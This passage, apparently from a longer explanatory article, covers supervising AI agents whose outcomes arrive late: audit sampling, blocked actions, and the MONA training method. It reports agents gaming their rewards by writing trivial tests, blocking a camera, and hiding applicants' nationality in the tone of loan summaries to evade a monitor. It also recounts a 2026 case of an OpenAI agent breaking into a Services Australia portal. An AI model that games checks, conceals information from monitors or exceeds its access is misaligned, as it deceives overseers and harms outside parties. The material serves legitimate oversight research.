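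Using either bound as a reward would bring back the false labels described earlier, but the lower bound is useful for granting permissions. If an agent gets access to customer data only once its lower bound passes 75%, it can't qualify by leaving cases unresolved.

### Following a random sample to the end

Bounds on the open cases don't reveal failures that the record counts as successes. To find those, a supervisor can choose some cases at random and follow each one until its outcome is known. Suppose users flag 100 of 1,000 tasks as failed. The supervisor audits 90 of the other 900 and finds 9 failures, or 10%. There are then probably about 90 hidden failures among the 900, so the estimated failure rate is 19%, not 10%. In general, if users flag $F$ of $N$ tasks and an audit of $n$ unflagged tasks finds $k$ failures, the estimate is

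$$\hat f = \frac{F + (N-F)\,k/n}{N}.$$

The standard error in the example is 2.7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 14% and 24%. The precision depends mainly on the number of audits. If there were 100,000 tasks in the same proportions instead of 1,000, 90 audits would still give a standard error of 2.8 points. Halving the standard error in the original example would take about 280 audits.

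Auditing only the complaints can't produce this estimate. If the supervisor checks all 100 flagged tasks and finds that 5 of the complaints were mistaken, the recorded failure rate falls to 9.5%, further from the true rate. This audit finds false alarms but never a failure that nobody noticed. An agent trained on its results would still benefit from hiding its failures.

These figures come from standard sampling theory, but they need care when applied to agents. An audit that stops too early misses late failures, just as the original record does. If half of the hidden failures surface only after the auditor closes the case, the expected estimate is 14.5% instead of 19%. Some audited cases may also never resolve. If 15 of the 90 don't, between 9 and 24 of the 90 failed, and the estimate could be anywhere from 19% to 34% even before sampling error. It is therefore better to audit fewer cases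 and finish all of them.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes far more audits. With hidden failure rates like those in the example, the supervisor would need about 1,500 audits of each version before a 2-percentage-point difference was twice its standard error. The supervisor can audit suspicious cases more often than others, as long as every case has a known chance of selection and the estimate corrects for the unequal chances with importance weighting.

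### Actions the supervisor blocked

Supervisors also create missing data when they block an action. If a supervisor stops an agent from deleting a folder of old backups, nobody finds out whether the deletion would have done harm. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies this kind of gap using bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial only if the judge releases that person.

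Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 risky actions. The supervisor blocks 200 and allows 800, of which 40 do harm. The share of harmful proposals is then between 4%, if none of the blocked actions would have done harm, and 24%, if all of them would have.

The gap is worse if the supervisor knows something that isn't in the record. Suppose the agent proposes to delete 100 backup folders, and the supervisor phones the owners and blocks the 40 deletions where someone still needs the files. One of the 60 allowed deletions does harm. A model trained on this record would estimate that fewer than 2% of such deletions are harmful. If it took over the approvals without phoning the owners, 41 of the 100 deletions could do harm. Reweighting the 60 allowed cases wouldn't help, because the reason for blocking the others isn't in the data.

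Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, *contraction*, relies on some decision makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a company assigns requests at random to two supervisors, 1,000 each. The lenient one allows 900, of which 60 do harm, and the strict one allows 800, of which 40 do harm. To test an automatic rule, the company applies it to the lenient supervisor's 900 cases and rejects the 100 it rates as riskiest. If 35 of those were harmful, 25 harmful cases remain among the other 800, compared with the strict supervisor's 40, so the rule does better at the same approval rate. The comparison leaves out the 100 requests that the lenient supervisor blocked, so it is fair only if the rule would have blocked them too.

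A supervisor can also allow a random share of the actions that would normally be blocked. If the supervisor allows 20 out of 200 such actions and 6 do harm, then blocking would be justified for an estimated 60 of the 200, although with such a small sample the true share could be roughly 10% to 50%. This is only acceptable for actions that someone can undo. For the rest, the supervisor can run the action in a copy of the system, which shows some of the consequences.

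### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves of

Another approach is to train the agent without waiting for outcomes at all. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for all the rewards that come after it. MONA gives it credit only for the immediate reward $r^I$ and for the overseer's approval $r^A$, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task:

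$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

For the agent fixing double charges, $r^A$ could be an engineer's judgment of whether a proposed change to the billing code is a good next step. The month-end billing run never enters the training data, so its lateness can't distort that data. Using MONA to handle late results is an inference, because its developers at Google DeepMind wanted instead to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps working together.

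#### Three experiments

In the first experiment, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests, and its code for the same problem did sort the list. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. They had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which may have affected what it learned.

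In the second, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached about this level. Ordinary training exceeded it, although a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The ordinarily trained agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

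The monitor apparently did not cause this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The agent still hid it in the tone.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score with both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates for agents trained with PPO:

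| Training | Blocks the camera | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |

These rates come from data that the original team released, so they are not an independent replication. The ideal approval also came from a policy that already solved the task correctly, which a supervisor of real work wouldn't have.

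#### What the agent loses

A MONA agent can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve of it in advance.

The size of the loss depends on the overseer's approvals. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approvals equal the true value of each next state under that policy. If the approvals instead reflect how well a human expert would do from each state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume perfect training.

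The one-step agent on the grid failed more often when approvals were less accurate. Letting it plan several steps ahead restored its performance, but planning too far ahead brought back the camera trick. In a real task, nobody would know in advance how many steps are safe.

Heath tested approvals from a learned model, which is closer to what a developer would have. Two classifiers predicted whether an action would lead to intended behavior or to blocking the camera, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. The best run never blocked the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The low rate therefore doesn't measure the effect of using learned approval. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence of safety, because the agent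 had hardly learned to do anything.

#### Process and outcome supervision

*Outcome supervision* rewards the final result, and *process supervision* rewards individual steps. In a 2022 study of math word problems, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues found that the two methods produced correct final answers at similar rates, but that models trained only on final answers more often used faulty reasoning to reach correct ones. A developer who sees only final answers wouldn't notice this difference.

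Process supervision alone doesn't prevent reward hacking. In the two language-model experiments, the ordinary agent received the same step rewards as the MONA agent, but it hacked because its first step also earned credit for the final reward. GiGPO and HCAPO have the same weakness, since their step-level credit also comes from the final reward. MONA avoids this because later rewards don't affect the credit for earlier steps.

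This suggests that MONA has another advantage when outcomes arrive late, although no experiment in *MONA* tests it. A MONA agent would gain nothing from choosing fixes that fail just after the observation window closes, unless the overseer approved of them.

#### The objection that approval is a forecast

An overseer who approves a step is predicting its consequences, and an agent can easily exploit such predictions, as the shopping chatbots trained on immediate ratings showed. Farquhar and colleagues accept much of this objection. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states and rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by convincing the overseer that a bad action will work. MONA therefore does not address flattery or false claims within a single step.

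They reply that one step is easier to check than a long plan, and that the overseer can use other methods to check it. In training, an approval can come from a prediction market or a research project. That brings back some of the delay, but every action eventually gets a label.

They also argue that showing the overseer the outcome can make things worse. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model used the agent's summary to make the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the summary's approval. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality again affected the decisions. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a warning about hindsight methods such as RLHS, where the rater sees a simulated outcome.

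The two approaches protect against different errors. Hindsight helps when the agent can mislead the rater but can't affect how the outcome is measured, for example when the outcome is whether a television has 8K resolution. Approval is safer when the agent can influence the measurement, for example by writing its own tests or closing its own tickets. In many agent tasks, the agent can both mislead the rater and influence the measurement.

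A developer could train on approvals and use a random audit to find out how often approved work fails. This is an inference from the two sets of results. But if the developer retrains the overseer on the audited outcomes, the overseer may start to approve whatever has led to good recorded results, including tricks that nobody has recognized. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar risk with prediction markets. Traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, and the approval would then encourage the hack.

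### A breach found weeks later

A case from 2026 shows how long a supervisor can go without knowing about a serious failure. OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance program. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.

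OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, confirms that the unauthorized access happened in June during internal training and evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. All times are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
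|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

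*OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June. The two dates are consistent because it was still 18 June in the United States. The documents don't show exactly when OpenAI found the breach, only that it had done so by 12 August. The public knew of the breach by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's disclosure.

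The statement that the "government was told in September" is therefore accurate, but the agency and the prime minister's office learned at different times. OpenAI had written to an address meant for security tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an OpenAI executive conceded to Australian lawmakers in October that the company had handled the incident badly.

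OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. That finding is stronger evidence than an absence of complaints if the reviewers had the agent's full transcript, which would show what the portal sent back. Nothing in the timeline indicates that Services Australia noticed anything before the email arrived.

OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach. It took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 to report it. The two delays have different remedies. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and until then a count of known breaches for June would have left it out. A company could make such counts less misleading by also reporting how many runs it has reviewed and how many it hasn't.

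A random audit works well for common failures but would probably have missed this one. If one run in a million involves a breach, a random sample of 10,000 runs has only a 1% chance of including one. A sample with no breaches would still be compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 breaches in a billion runs. For rare and serious harm, a company has to search all its runs automatically, and the search will find only the kinds of breach it can recognize.

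In November, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, which ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes as a response to the incident. According to Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026), the plan would also require AI companies to report hacks. If such a rule had required OpenAI to report the breach within three days of discovering it, Services Australia would have received the email by 15 August instead of 10 September. The breach could still have been 57 days old by then, because a reporting deadline doesn't make companies find breaches sooner.
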